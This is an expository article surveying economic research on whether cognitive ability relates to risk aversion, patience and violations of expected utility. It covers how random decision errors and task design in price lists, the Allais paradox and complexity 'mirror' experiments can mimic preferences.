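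Counts close to five could also arise without random error, because people who are unsure what they want may simply switch near the middle of any list. Andersson and colleagues judge that earlier experiments with lopsided lists fit this habit and random error about equally well. The habit is systematic, so it would not strictly count as decision noise. Under either explanation, the number of safe choices depends partly on how the experimenter laid out the list.

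### Switching back and forth

Price lists also reveal some mistakes directly. Suppose a woman takes the riskier gamble in row 5 of the 2008 list, where it pays 5 or 100 crowns, but returns to the safer one in row 6, where the riskier gamble pays 5 or 110. She has ranked 5-or-100 above the safer gamble and the safer gamble above 5-or-110, so by transitivity she must prefer 5-or-100 to 5-or-110, which violates stochastic dominance. Researchers can count such switches as mistakes without deciding how much risk people ought to take.

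More able people switch back and forth less often. In a dataset of 672 students in Zurich described by Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues, 5.7 percent switched more than once. The correlation between multiple switching and the number of Raven's matrices solved was −0.21, stronger than either correlation with safe choices in Denmark. Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency*, studied 686 children and 2,332 adults. In both groups, scores on Raven's matrices and on the Cognitive Reflection Test each predicted inconsistent choices about risk. Among the children, both scores also predicted inconsistent choices about when to receive money.

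A person who switches only once can still switch in the wrong place. Andersson and colleagues got essentially the same results when they kept only people with a single switch, so excluding those who visibly contradict themselves doesn't solve the problem.

If more able people make fewer mistakes, different measures of their preferences should also agree more closely. Andersson and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Catherine Eckel, who measured students' attitudes to risk once with abstract gambles and once with gambles set in a realistic context. Students with lower grades were less consistent across the two measures. Grades reflect effort as well as ability, so this is weaker evidence than a result based on an intelligence test.

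### Estimating taste and noise together

Economists can try to separate preferences from mistakes with a structural model, a set of equations for how a person with given preferences chooses and how often she goes wrong. They then look for the values that best fit the observed choices. In the Andersson and colleagues working paper, the utility of x crowns is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures risk aversion. It is 0 for someone who doesn't mind risk and 0.3 for Ann and Beth. The probability of choosing the safer gamble is

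P(safer) = Φ(ΔEU / (τμ)).

Here ΔEU is the expected utility of the safer gamble minus that of the riskier one. Dividing by μ, the gap in utility between the best and worst prizes in the row, puts different rows on a common scale. The function Φ uses a bell curve to turn the result into a probability. The noise parameter τ determines how often people choose the gamble they like less. When τ is close to zero, they almost always choose the gamble they prefer, and when it is very large, they choose each gamble about half the time.

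Under this formula, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. The estimate of τ for the whole sample was 0.228. With that much noise, someone with Ann's preferences would choose the safer gamble 49 percent of the time in row 4 of the 2008 list, where the two gambles are almost equally good to her. She would still choose it 13 percent of the time in row 10, where it pays 40 crowns on average and the riskier gamble pays 112.50.

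The economists first allowed risk aversion to vary with ability but assumed that everyone was equally noisy. Each additional puzzle solved was then associated with a fall of 0.008 in γ, a weakly significant result. When they let noise vary with ability too, the fall in γ shrank to 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero. Noise fell by 0.009 per puzzle, with a standard error of 0.001, so someone who solved three more puzzles, about one standard deviation, was about 12 percent less noisy.

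This is good evidence that abler people make fewer mistakes, but weaker evidence that they have the same taste for risk as less able people. The estimate of 0.004 has a standard error of 0.004, so the data are compatible with the original effect of 0.008.

Andersson and colleagues argue that the difference between risk aversion and error matters for policy. People with lower ability are less likely to own shares, even compared with others of similar wealth and education. If they avoid shares because they dislike risk, encouraging them to invest would go against their preferences, but if they avoid shares by mistake, clearer financial products or better financial education could make them better off.

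### Preferences and guessing among Chinese schoolchildren

Later studies have used richer models of error. Chavez, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, studied 2,204 fifth-graders in Mianzhu, Sichuan, China. The children made 60 choices on six price lists and completed 60 of Raven's matrices, and their teachers rated their personalities. Children who scored higher on the matrices switched back and forth less.

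In this model, a child can go wrong in two ways. She may think about a choice but misjudge which option she prefers, or she may not think about it and guess. Like *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2024), the model assumes that people decide how much effort to make. The economists estimated that boys guessed in about 13 percent of their choices and girls in about 16 percent. IQ and personality had weak direct effects on preferences but strong effects on misjudgment and guessing.

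Most models assume that a person's errors are independent from one row to the next. Chavez and colleagues instead found that about 40 percent of the variance in the children's misjudgments was persistent, meaning that a child tended to err in the same direction in every choice. They treat this as a lasting feature of how well the child decides. But a persistent error towards the riskier option is very hard to distinguish from a taste for risk, so some of what they count as noise may be preference.

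Conclusions about preferences also depended heavily on the utility function. In the simplest model, girls were 12 percent more averse to risk than boys. After the economists added persistent errors and guessing and let risk aversion vary with the size of the prizes, boys were 29 percent more averse than girls. A revised version of the paper, Chavez Padilla, Feng and colleagues (2026), reports that girls are less averse than boys to small gambles but more averse to large ones. The finding that ability and personality mainly affect the quality of decisions held despite these changes.

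In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are Economists’ Preferences Psychologists’ Personality Traits?* (2024), the economist Tomáš Jagelka similarly reports that cognitive skill is related to people's mistakes, while personality is related to differences in what they prefer. The Danish estimates fit this division. More agreeable people and those more open to experience were more averse to risk, and this hardly changed when the economists let noise vary between people. Among the Chinese children, however, even personality had little direct effect on preferences.

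### Two reviews of the evidence

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, reach different conclusions about whether mistakes explain the link. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) combined 97 studies of gambles over gains, with 90,723 participants. The average correlation between ability and risk aversion was −0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to −0.05. More able people were slightly more willing to take risks, but ability accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in risk aversion. There was no clear relationship in 41 studies of gambles that could win or lose money, or in 12 studies of gambles over losses alone.

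Cognitive ability appears to be more strongly linked to patience than to risk aversion. Lilleholt cites an earlier meta-analysis of 24 studies that found an average correlation of −0.23 between ability and delay discounting. Mistakes can bias estimates from lists of payments at different dates in the same way as estimates from lists of gambles, so this correlation may also partly reflect mistakes rather than preferences.

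Lilleholt tested the Danish explanation by examining whether the link was stronger on tasks where the riskier option was more often the better bet. It was not stronger for gains, so Lilleholt concluded that random errors by less able people were probably not the whole explanation.

Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues analyzed 62 correlations from 30 studies and reached the opposite conclusion. Their overall estimate of the correlation was −0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.08 to 0.02. They also grouped the tasks by how risk-averse someone choosing at random would appear.

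| How a random chooser would appear | Number of correlations | Average correlation between ability and risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Averse to risk | 36 | −0.10 |
| Indifferent to risk | 10 | 0.02 |
| Fond of risk | 14 | 0.01 |

The negative link thus appeared only where mistakes would create one. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues reanalysed Lilleholt's data, pooling gains and losses, and found that the design of the task also mattered there. But an overall correlation of −0.05 remained, and its interval excluded zero.

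The table does not fit their explanation perfectly. If mistakes were the only cause, tasks that make random choosers look fond of risk should produce a clearly positive correlation, as the 2009 Danish list did. The average correlation for such tasks was only 0.01. One possible reason is that a small real link in the other direction cancels part of the bias.

Some tasks may also have been misclassified. The paper's list of studies classes the German price list as one on which people who choose at random look fond of risk, although its text explains why they look averse to it. The list also classifies the same Danish tasks differently depending on which ability test the correlation used. If these classifications went into the analysis, the estimated effect of task design is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

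### The case for a real link

In a 2018 review, Dohmen and his co-authors pointed out that noise can hide a real relationship between ability and preferences as well as create a false one. The Danish experiment showed that price lists can produce a correlation of either sign, but that doesn't prove the true correlation is zero. The review also suggested that the conflicting results might come from differences between gambles over gains and over losses.

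Some evidence supports this suggestion. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues used a questionnaire in which each new gamble depended on a person's earlier answers, to reduce measurement error. As Lilleholt reports, more able people were less averse to risk when they could only gain but more averse when they could also lose. Burks's truck drivers showed a similar pattern. But on their list with losses, mistakes would also make less able people look less averse to risk, so the design of the list could explain the result just as well.

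A Swedish study of male twins used survey questions instead of a price list and also found that more able men were less averse to risk. The researchers argued that their measures predicted behaviour better once they corrected for mistakes. Andersson and colleagues object that this correction assumed everyone was equally prone to error, an assumption that created a misleading link in their own data.

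The relationship may also be curved. Lilleholt cites an analysis of two large American surveys in which the people with the highest and lowest ability were the most willing to take risks. A single correlation would largely miss this pattern, and studies that sampled different parts of the ability range could get opposite results.

The Danish experiment allows a rough estimate of the true correlation. For someone with Ann's preferences, mistakes on the two lists bias the results equally in opposite directions, so averaging the two correlations should remove most of the bias. Among the 905 people who remained in both samples, the correlations were −0.120 and 0.084, which average about −0.02. Sampling error is about 0.06 in either direction, giving a range from −0.08 to 0.04, which includes both zero and Lilleholt's estimate of −0.07.

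## Frederick's three puzzles: reflection and patience

The Cognitive Reflection Test grew out of a study at Princeton, where Frederick noticed that people who answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem were less willing to wait for money than people who answered 5 cents. He added the other two puzzles and gave all three to respondents over 26 months, starting in January 2003. Most received $8 for a 45-minute questionnaire, but picnickers waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston got an ice cream bar.

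The questionnaires also included choices between money now and money later, and between sure sums and gambles. Frederick compared people who solved none of the puzzles with those who solved all three. The questions varied from study to study, so the number of people in each comparison ranges from 45 to over 1,300.

### Money now or money later

| Choice | Yearly return for waiting | Solved none: chose to wait | Solved all three: chose to wait |
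|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month | 280% | 35% | 60% |
| $100 now or $140 next year | 40% | 22% | 37% |
| $100 now or $1,100 in ten years | 27% | 47% | 57% |
| $9 now or $100 in ten years | 27% | 40% | 46% |
| 30-minute massage in two weeks or 45-minute massage in November | – | 28% | 27% |

The gap is widest for the one-month wait. Frederick suggests that a thoughtful person can find good reasons to refuse 27 percent a year for ten years, because the payer might default, inflation might reduce the money's value, or she might be richer by then and need it less. None of these reasons justifies refusing 280 percent a year for one month. More reflection should therefore change answers to the one-month question more than answers to the ten-year ones.

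Almost all of these choices were hypothetical. In the one question with real money, people named the smallest sum they would take in four days instead of $170 in two months. Low scorers averaged $116 and high scorers $133.

### Gambles with worse odds

High scorers were also more willing to gamble for gains. Given a choice between $100 for sure and a 75 percent chance of $200, 38 percent of them gambled, compared with 19 percent of low scorers. The gamble pays $150 on average, so high scorers might simply have been more likely to work out the average and base their choice on it.

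To test this, Frederick included five gambles that paid less on average than the sure sum, such as a 25 percent chance of $200 instead of a certain $100. High scorers still gambled more often, in 31 percent of these choices compared with 19 percent for low scorers. The difference was significant for the five gambles together but not for any single one. Random guessing by low scorers cannot explain it, because that would have pushed their share up towards 50 percent.

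With losses, the pattern reversed. When the choice was between losing $100 for sure and a 75 percent chance of losing $200, 54 percent of low scorers gambled, but only 31 percent of high scorers did. Low scorers avoided risk for gains and sought it for losses, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory predicts. High scorers did not switch, but most of them also refused the 75 percent chance of winning $200. Frederick points out that expected utility theory cannot explain this well, since $100 is a tiny part of anyone's wealth.

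### When a preference can be wrong

Frederick thought high scorers' preferences can be a guide to some choices, but not to matters of taste. In his view, it makes sense to copy a brilliant neighbour's choice of mortgage, but Einstein's liking for apples is no reason to give up oranges. His data include one such difference in taste, with 67 percent of low scorers preferring *People* magazine to the *New Yorker* and 64 percent of high scorers preferring the *New Yorker*.

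He made an exception for a choice between $500 for sure and a 15 percent chance of $1,000,000. In an eight-puzzle version of the test, 25 percent of those who solved none took the gamble, compared with 82 percent of those who solved them all. Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers the $500 must consider a million dollars less than seven times as valuable as $500. Frederick thought it very unlikely that less reflective people value money this way, and called the $500 the wrong answer. His argument depends on what a million dollars is worth to people, so it applies equally to the 40 percent of high scorers on the three-puzzle test who took the $500.

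### Impatience and changes of mind

A person can refuse to wait and still have coherent preferences. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each period of delay. In exponential discounting, this fraction, δ, is the same for every period. Present-biased discounting also multiplies the value of any delayed reward by a second fraction, β.

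Suppose three people can each choose between $100 now and $110 in a month. Carla and Dan discount exponentially, with monthly δs of 0.95 and 0.85 respectively. Emma has Carla's δ but also a β of 0.8. The table shows what each payment is worth to them today, first for this choice and then for the same choice with both payments a year later.

| | $100 now | $110 in 1 month | $100 in 12 months | $110 in 13 months |
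|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | **100.00** | **104.50** | 54.04 | 56.47 |
| Dan | 100.00 | 93.50 | 14.22 | 13.30 |
| Emma | 100.00 | 83.60 | 43.23 | 45.17 |

Carla always waits and Dan never does. Emma plans to wait when both payments are at least a year away, but takes the $100 when the day comes. For Carla, adding a year to both dates multiplies the values of both payments by the same number, so her ranking cannot change. The same is true for Dan. For Emma, β reduces only the later payment when the $100 is immediate, but reduces both payments when neither is immediate. Dan is therefore impatient but consistent over time, whereas Emma is inconsistent. *Theoretical frameworks for neuroeconomics of intertemporal choice* (2011) similarly treats a high discount rate as compatible with rational choice, and preference reversals as the anomaly.

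Whether abler people are more patient and whether they are more consistent over time are thus separate questions. Frederick's data mainly concern patience, but they allow a rough check on consistency. An exponential discounter who would wait for a return of 27 percent a year would also wait for 40 percent, so at least as many people should wait for the $140 as for the $1,100. Far fewer did. Among low scorers, 22 percent waited for the $140 and 47 percent for the $1,100; among high scorers, the figures were 37 and 57 percent. Different people answered the two questions, so this is weak evidence, but it gives little sign that reflective people discount at a constant rate.

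### The truck drivers

Burks and his co-authors estimated β and δ for their trainee truck drivers. Each trainee made 28 choices between $80 at a later date and a smaller sum, from $45 to $75, at an earlier one. The dates ranged from the same day to 30 days ahead. Two randomly selected trainees in each session received the payment they had chosen in one of the 28 decisions.

Trainees with higher scores on Raven's matrices had a higher β and a higher δ, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.13. The relationships held after the economists controlled for education, income, age and personality. The two links were about equally strong, which suggests that ability doesn't help people mainly by restraining their impulses. If it did, it should have had a stronger link with β, which matters only when one of the payments is immediate. Trainees in the top quarter on the matrices were also about 15 percent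 more likely than those in the bottom quarter to answer the time questions without switching back and forth, but someone who answers without switching can still change her plans later.

Burks and his co-authors also followed the trainees at work. The company lent them the cost of their training and would cancel the debt if they stayed a year, but more than half left sooner and owed the full amount. Trainees who scored in the top quarter on the matrices were about twice as likely to stay for six months as those in the bottom quarter. Patience does not seem to explain this difference, since staying correlated with β at only 0.06 and with δ at 0.01.

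A test of planning was a better predictor of staying than the matrices were. In this game, the trainee and a computer took turns adding one, two or three points to a shared total, each trying to be the one to reach 15, so the trainee had to reason backwards from the goal. The link between the matrices and staying weakened once the economists accounted for scores in this game. More able trainees were also better at predicting what others would do in a prisoner's dilemma, and they distinguished more sharply between partners who had sent them money and those who had not.

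### How strong is the link with patience?

The correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting that Lilleholt cited comes from *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008), which pooled 26 results. It amounts to about 5 percent of shared variance. The correlation did not depend on the kind of intelligence test or the method of measuring discounting, and Shamosh and Gray found no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. It was weaker in studies where chance decided whether people received what they chose, as it did for the truck drivers.

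Later large studies agree fairly well. The 2021 review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* cites two that found correlations between 0.17 and 0.31 in size. Other results are weaker. Scores on Frederick's puzzles correlated with patience at only 0.12, and scores on the Wonderlic intelligence test had a correlation of zero with patience among 837 people.

In *The role of cognitive reflection in decision making*, Sajid and Li (2019) gave the three puzzles to 601 managers at companies listed in Pakistan and asked whether they would take a prize of 2 million rupees at once or wait a month for 5 percent more. Managers who solved more puzzles were more likely to wait, with a correlation of 0.15. A single yes-or-no question measures patience crudely, so the true correlation is probably higher.

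Grüner (2021) tried to repeat the German study by Dohmen and colleagues with agricultural students and farmers, but found only a negligible link between ability and impatience, according to FORRT's *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* Overall, people with higher cognitive ability seem to be modestly more patient on these tasks.

### Arithmetic, trust, money and memory

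Perhaps high scorers are simply better at seeing that $400 on $3,400 is an enormous return for a month. The two groups gave almost the same answers to the massage question, which needed no such calculation. They also differed little over whether to have a tooth pulled today or in two weeks. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point out that the puzzles require numerical skill.

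Other results suggest that more than arithmetic is involved. Low scorers would pay $4.54 on average to have a book arrive overnight instead of in two weeks, while high scorers would pay $2.18. Among the students who reported their SAT scores, verbal scores correlated with patience at 0.15, while mathematics scores had no reliable correlation with it. Shamosh and Gray also found that verbal tests predicted patience as well as other tests did.

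Frederick found that the gap between low and high scorers was larger for payments promised in a month than for those promised in ten years. Doubting that a payment will arrive is a good reason to take the money now, but if low scorers were mainly less trusting, the gap should have been larger for the ten-year promises.

People who are short of cash may also be unable to wait, and they tend to score lower on cognitive tests. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis that put the difference at 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations. But income does not seem to explain the whole link between cognitive scores and patience. Among the truck drivers, the link remained after adjustment for household income. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues,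 2012) adjusted for income and education among 388 older people in Chicago, and those with lower cognitive scores still discounted more. Neither adjustment accounts for a sudden need for cash, such as an overdue bill.

Working memory might help people keep a distant reward in mind while a nearer one tempts them. In *Individual differences in delay discounting*, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues (2008) tested this with 103 adults. People with better working memory discounted less, but working memory added nothing to the prediction once the researchers accounted for general intelligence. By contrast, the 2021 review describes a study of 99 people in which intelligence no longer predicted discounting after the researchers jointly accounted for executive function (the mental control that includes planning and resisting distraction) and a habit of thinking about the future. Both samples are too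 small to settle which ability matters.

### Noise that looks like impatience

Burks and his co-authors argued that if ability only reduced mistakes, less able people's choices would be more scattered but not more impatient on average. Whether that is true depends on how the lists are designed, as with the Danish lists for risk. On the truck drivers' seven-row lists, a trainee who tossed a coin for each row would take the smaller sum three or four times, and so appear willing to give up roughly a quarter of the money to avoid a wait of at most a month.

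Frederick's simplest comparisons are less open to this objection. Guessing could have lowered the share of people who waited for the $3,800 from 60 to 50 percent, but not to 35. In the choice involving $140, guessing would have made low scorers look more patient than they were.

### The difficulty of valuing delayed sums

People can also systematically misjudge delayed payments. Their impatience usually looks hyperbolic, meaning they demand a very high rate of return for short waits and a much lower one for long waits. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested in *Complexity and Time* whether this pattern comes from people's feelings about waiting or from the difficulty of the calculation.

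They asked 500 people to value delayed payments and "mirrors" of them. A mirror of $50 in 12 months was $50 shrunk by 4 percent 12 times and paid immediately, so it was worth $30.64 to anyone, however impatient. Yet people undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, as if they were discounting hyperbolically. The implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of real delay, and by 4.8 points for every 12 extra rounds of shrinking in the mirrors. People's answers to the two kinds of question correlated at 0.34.

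In another experiment, Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some of the questions. When people were certain and gave the same answer twice, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as large as in the other decisions. The decline was larger when the economists imposed a time limit and wrote payments or dates as sums to work out, such as (4×8/2)+(8×9/2)−12 for $40. Distrust is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern also appeared with food vouchers that people could see in their accounts immediately but could not use until later.

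The same errors make people's valuations contradict one another. Suppose a woman says that $100 in a year is worth $80 to her today. She also says that $100 in a year is worth $85 in six months, and that $85 in six months is worth $72 today. By transitivity, $100 in a year should be worth $72 today, not $80. Enke and colleagues found this contradiction only among people who were unsure of their answers, and found just as much of it in the mirrors.

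Unsure people looked less patient than others over short delays but more patient over long ones. If less reflective people find delayed sums harder to value, this could explain why Frederick found a large gap in patience at one month and a small one at ten years. It would also mean that experiments with short delays, including the one with the truck drivers, exaggerate the link between ability and patience.

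Difficulty does not explain everything, though. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months into the future, people became 3 to 4 percentage points less impatient per year, a small but genuine present bias like Emma's. This shift was unrelated to how unsure people were and did not appear in the mirrors. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) derives the hyperbolic pattern from the difficulty of comparing options, but it also does not attribute all of the pattern to mistakes.

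These results weaken the evidence from the truck drivers on consistency over time. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ model to the mirrors, they got a β of 0.85, even though the mirrors involved no delay. Burks and his co-authors used the same kind of model, so the higher β of their abler trainees may partly reflect fewer valuation errors. A better test of whether abler people stick to their plans would be to compare how people of different ability choose when both dates move into the future.

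Some people seem to regard their own impatience as a possible mistake. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who worried about choosing badly were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

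## The Allais paradox in the population: who violates expected utility

The best-known evidence against expected utility theory comes from two choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The first choice is between gambles A and A\*, and the second is between B and B\*. The table shows what each gamble pays when a person draws one of 100 lottery tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
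|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| A\* | nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| B | €1 million | €1 million | nothing |
| B\* | nothing | €5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, which makes them millionaires for certain. In the second choice they will probably win nothing anyway, so they choose B\* for its larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. Writing u(1) for the utility of €1 million, a person who prefers A to A\* must have

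u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

A person who prefers B\* to B must have

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1),

which contradicts the earlier result. The table shows how this violates the independence axiom. Within each choice, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first 11 tickets should matter, and on those tickets the two choices are identical.

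A person who chooses A and B\* violates independence but not transitivity, since she can rank all four gambles without a cycle, and she has not chosen a dominated gamble. She may also have chosen by mistake. Someone who tosses a coin for each choice will violate independence half the time, but she will pick A\* and B as often as A and B\*. In a 1989 experiment by the economist John Conlisk, 43.6 percent of students chose A and B\* and only 6.8 percent chose A\* and B, a difference too large for random guessing alone to explain.

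### The Dutch panel

The economists Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller gave Allais's problem to the CentERpanel, the Dutch household panel that Choi and colleagues used for their budget experiment, and reported the results in 2012. Of the 1,676 members who logged on, 1,426 took part. Each participant saw one of three versions, chosen at random.

| Prizes | Payment | Violated independence |
|---|---|---|
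| €1 million and €5 million | Hypothetical | 49.5% |
| €5 and €25 | Hypothetical | 19.6% |
| €5 and €25 | Real | 25.6% |

In all three versions, significantly more people chose A and B\* than A\* and B. Huck and Müller suggest that violations were so common with the large prizes because hardly anyone has experience with millions.

More educated people violated independence less often in both versions with small prizes, but education made no difference in the version with millions. Across all versions, people with jobs and higher incomes violated it less often. People who held financial assets also violated it less often, by about 8 percentage points, but people with a savings account violated it about 5 points more often. Age and sex made no significant difference after adjustment for the other characteristics. The study did not test cognitive ability, so education is only a rough substitute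 for it.

The education result may have little to do with independence. With the small prizes, A pays €5 and A\* pays €6.95 on average, while B pays €0.55 on average and B\* pays €2.50. Someone who always takes the higher average chooses A\* and B\*, and so satisfies independence without thinking about it. Many more people made these two choices when the prizes were small. If educated people are more likely to choose by averages when little is at stake, they will violate independence less often in the small versions. With millions at stake, an educated person has good reason to ignore the averages and take the certain million.

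Huck and Müller also gave the problem to 223 students at Tilburg University. The students' violation rates were about 15 percentage points lower than the panel's in every version. The difference could reflect cognitive ability, but the students were also younger and made their choices in a laboratory rather than at home.

### Why aversion to small gambles is an anomaly

Expected utility theory allows people to dislike risk, but it has trouble explaining a strong dislike of small risks. Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is “Behavioral”?*, tested whether more able students show less of this dislike. In one of their questions, students at a high school in Santiago, Chile, chose between 250 pesos for certain (about $0.40 at the time) and an even chance of 550 pesos or nothing.

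Suppose a student takes the 250 pesos and would do so however much money she already had. Going from 250 to 550 pesos, a gain of 300, is worth no more to her than going from nothing to 250. Each of the upper 300 pesos is therefore worth, on average, at most 250/300, or five-sixths, as much to her as each of the first 250. If each extra peso is worth less to her the more she has, an extra peso is worth at most five-sixths as much once she is 550 pesos richer.

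The same step applies again at her new wealth. After 100 steps she is 55,000 pesos, or about $87, richer, and an extra peso is worth at most (5/6)^100, or roughly one eighty-millionth, of what it was worth at the start. Nobody values money like this. The economist Matthew Rabin made the general argument in 2000, showing that an expected-utility maximizer who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

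The argument assumes that people care about their total wealth. A student who considers each gamble separately, ignoring the money she already has, can dislike small risks and still satisfy independence. Her ranking of the gambles would be coherent, though she would give up money on average whenever she refused a favourable one.

### Test scores in a Chilean school

Benjamin and colleagues ran one study with 92 high school seniors in 2004 and a second with 81 in 2005. Most students had attended the same school since the age of four or five, so differences in schooling are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers measured ability mainly by the students' mathematics scores on practice papers for the national university entrance exam, and counted how often each student chose the option with the higher average payoff.

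They also asked students to choose between 500 pesos immediately and a sum between 450 and 950 pesos a week later, and counted how often each student took the larger sum. Refusing 550 pesos in a week means turning down a 10 percent return for a week's wait, which is hard to justify by ordinary impatience. Distrust was an unlikely reason, since 90 of the 92 students in the first study said they believed the later payment would arrive.

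In the first study, students with higher scores were less averse to small gambles and more patient. A one-standard-deviation increase in the mathematics score raised a student's chance of always choosing the option with the higher average payoff by about half of its typical level, and her chance of always taking the larger, later sum by about a third. The second study again found a strong link with patience, but a weaker one with risk aversion.

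As on the German price list, random errors would make students look risk-averse, so they could explain part of that result. In the first study, 22 of the 92 students switched back and forth between the safe and risky options, and the estimated link with risk tended to shrink when Benjamin and colleagues left them out. Random errors are less likely to explain the result for patience, because only five students switched back and forth on those choices in the first study and one in the second.

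Inability to do the arithmetic is not a good explanation either. In the second study, students compared 250 with sums such as (650 × ½) + (0 × ½), and only five of the 81 made any mistake. But students with higher cognitive ability may have been more likely to do the calculation without being asked.

The second study also asked students to choose between payments four and five weeks away. Scores had no significant link with patience in these choices. This might mean that ability mainly reduces the pull of immediate money, but the sample was too small to show that scores were more strongly linked to patience when one payment was immediate. Students with higher scores also did not make significantly fewer present-biased choices.

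One behaviour the economists studied, sharing money, is hard to call a mistake. They gave each student 200 pesos and let her share it with an anonymous classmate. Mathematics scores had no clear relationship with how much students gave away.

### The same gambles five times

If violations of expected utility are mostly slips, people should make fewer of them with practice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested this in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, with 308 people in Bonn and St Andrews. They presented 15 menus of two to four gambles five times each, with no feedback between rounds. Participants could postpone a choice, but if the computer later picked that menu for payment, they had to choose then and pay a fee of €0.50 or £0.50.

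| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit a strict ranking of the gambles | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices also fit expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Average time per choice | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

People thus became more consistent while spending less than half as long on each choice. After the last round, the economists showed people the pairs on which they had changed their minds and asked which gamble they now preferred, without saying which they had chosen first. People picked their later choice 71 percent of the time. The changes look more like people working out what they wanted than like continued guessing.

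Practice led more people to maximize expected utility, mostly by making their choices more consistent in general. Among people whose choices fitted some strict ranking, the share who also fitted expected utility was 70 percent in both the first round and the last.

Dohmen and Gerasimou measured ability with 16 reasoning questions. Of the 195 people who did not have a consistent ranking at the start, 78 had one by the last round. These learners had solved 63 percent of the questions, compared with 58 percent for the 117 who never became consistent. People who learned to maximize expected utility also scored higher than those who did not, 63 percent compared with 60 percent, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Dohmen and Gerasimou call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they compared the groups on eight combinations of questions, so some differences would probably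 look significant by chance.

### Do the violations come from risk or from difficulty?

The usual explanation of Allais's result comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which the weight people give an outcome differs from its probability. They treat the step from a 99 percent chance to certainty as much larger than the step from 10 to 11 percent, which makes A attractive in the first choice and B\* in the second. They also give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. Violators may have stable preferences that expected utility theory fails to describe if this weighting reflects how they feel about risk, but the violations are mistakes if it arises because gambles are hard to evaluate.

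Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate the two by removing the risk. He asked people to value gambles, such as a 10 percent chance of $25, and "mirrors" of them. This gamble's mirror pays 10 percent of $25, or $2.50, for certain. People overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in a similar pattern to the gambles, often by as much, and appeared loss-averse even when they could not lose. Those who made larger errors on the mirrors also departed further from expected value on the gambles. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes caused by complexity. Enke and colleagues later used the same method to study delayed payments.

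Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing design. They found that 75 percent of participants had made errors on comprehension questions. These participants chose dominated options five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies, and the similarity between valuations of gambles and mirrors depended on them. The other 25 percent largely valued the mirrors at what they were worth.

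This is a serious objection, because someone who mistakes a mirror for a gamble will value both the same way. This confusion would produce both the similarity Oprea found and the correlation between the two tasks. Data Colada, a blog that Simonsohn helps write, adds that Oprea never explains how complexity affects valuations or why it should lead to the same predictions as prospect theory.

Oprea answered that his critics had refuted claims he did not make, and that their objections do not undermine his argument that complexity influences how people value gambles. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, he denied that he wanted to replace prospect theory with complexity. He wrote that the theory describes what people do, and that researchers have never settled why they do it. This position is more modest than the title of his article suggests, and it is compatible with his critics' finding that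 people who understood the mirrors still valued gambles differently.

### People's uncertainty about their own choices

Research on cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether her valuation is right, offers one answer to Data Colada's question. In their 2023 article *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber asked people to value gambles and then to state how sure they were that their valuation was close to what the gamble was worth to them. Less certain people changed their valuations less when the probabilities changed. When the researchers made the gambles harder to understand, people became less certain and their valuations responded even less to the probabilities.

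Suppose a risk-neutral woman is unsure what a gamble on $25 is worth, so she shifts her answer 30 percent of the way towards $12.50, the middle of the possible range. She then values a 10 percent chance of winning at $5.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90 percent chance at $19.50 instead of $22.50. This makes her look risk-seeking when the chance of winning is small and risk-averse when it is large. If the $25 is a loss, the same shift makes her look risk-averse when the chance of losing is small and risk-seeking when it is large. Prospect theory describes this pattern. She would make the same errors with mirrors, which pay a gamble's expected value for certain, if she found them as hard to value.

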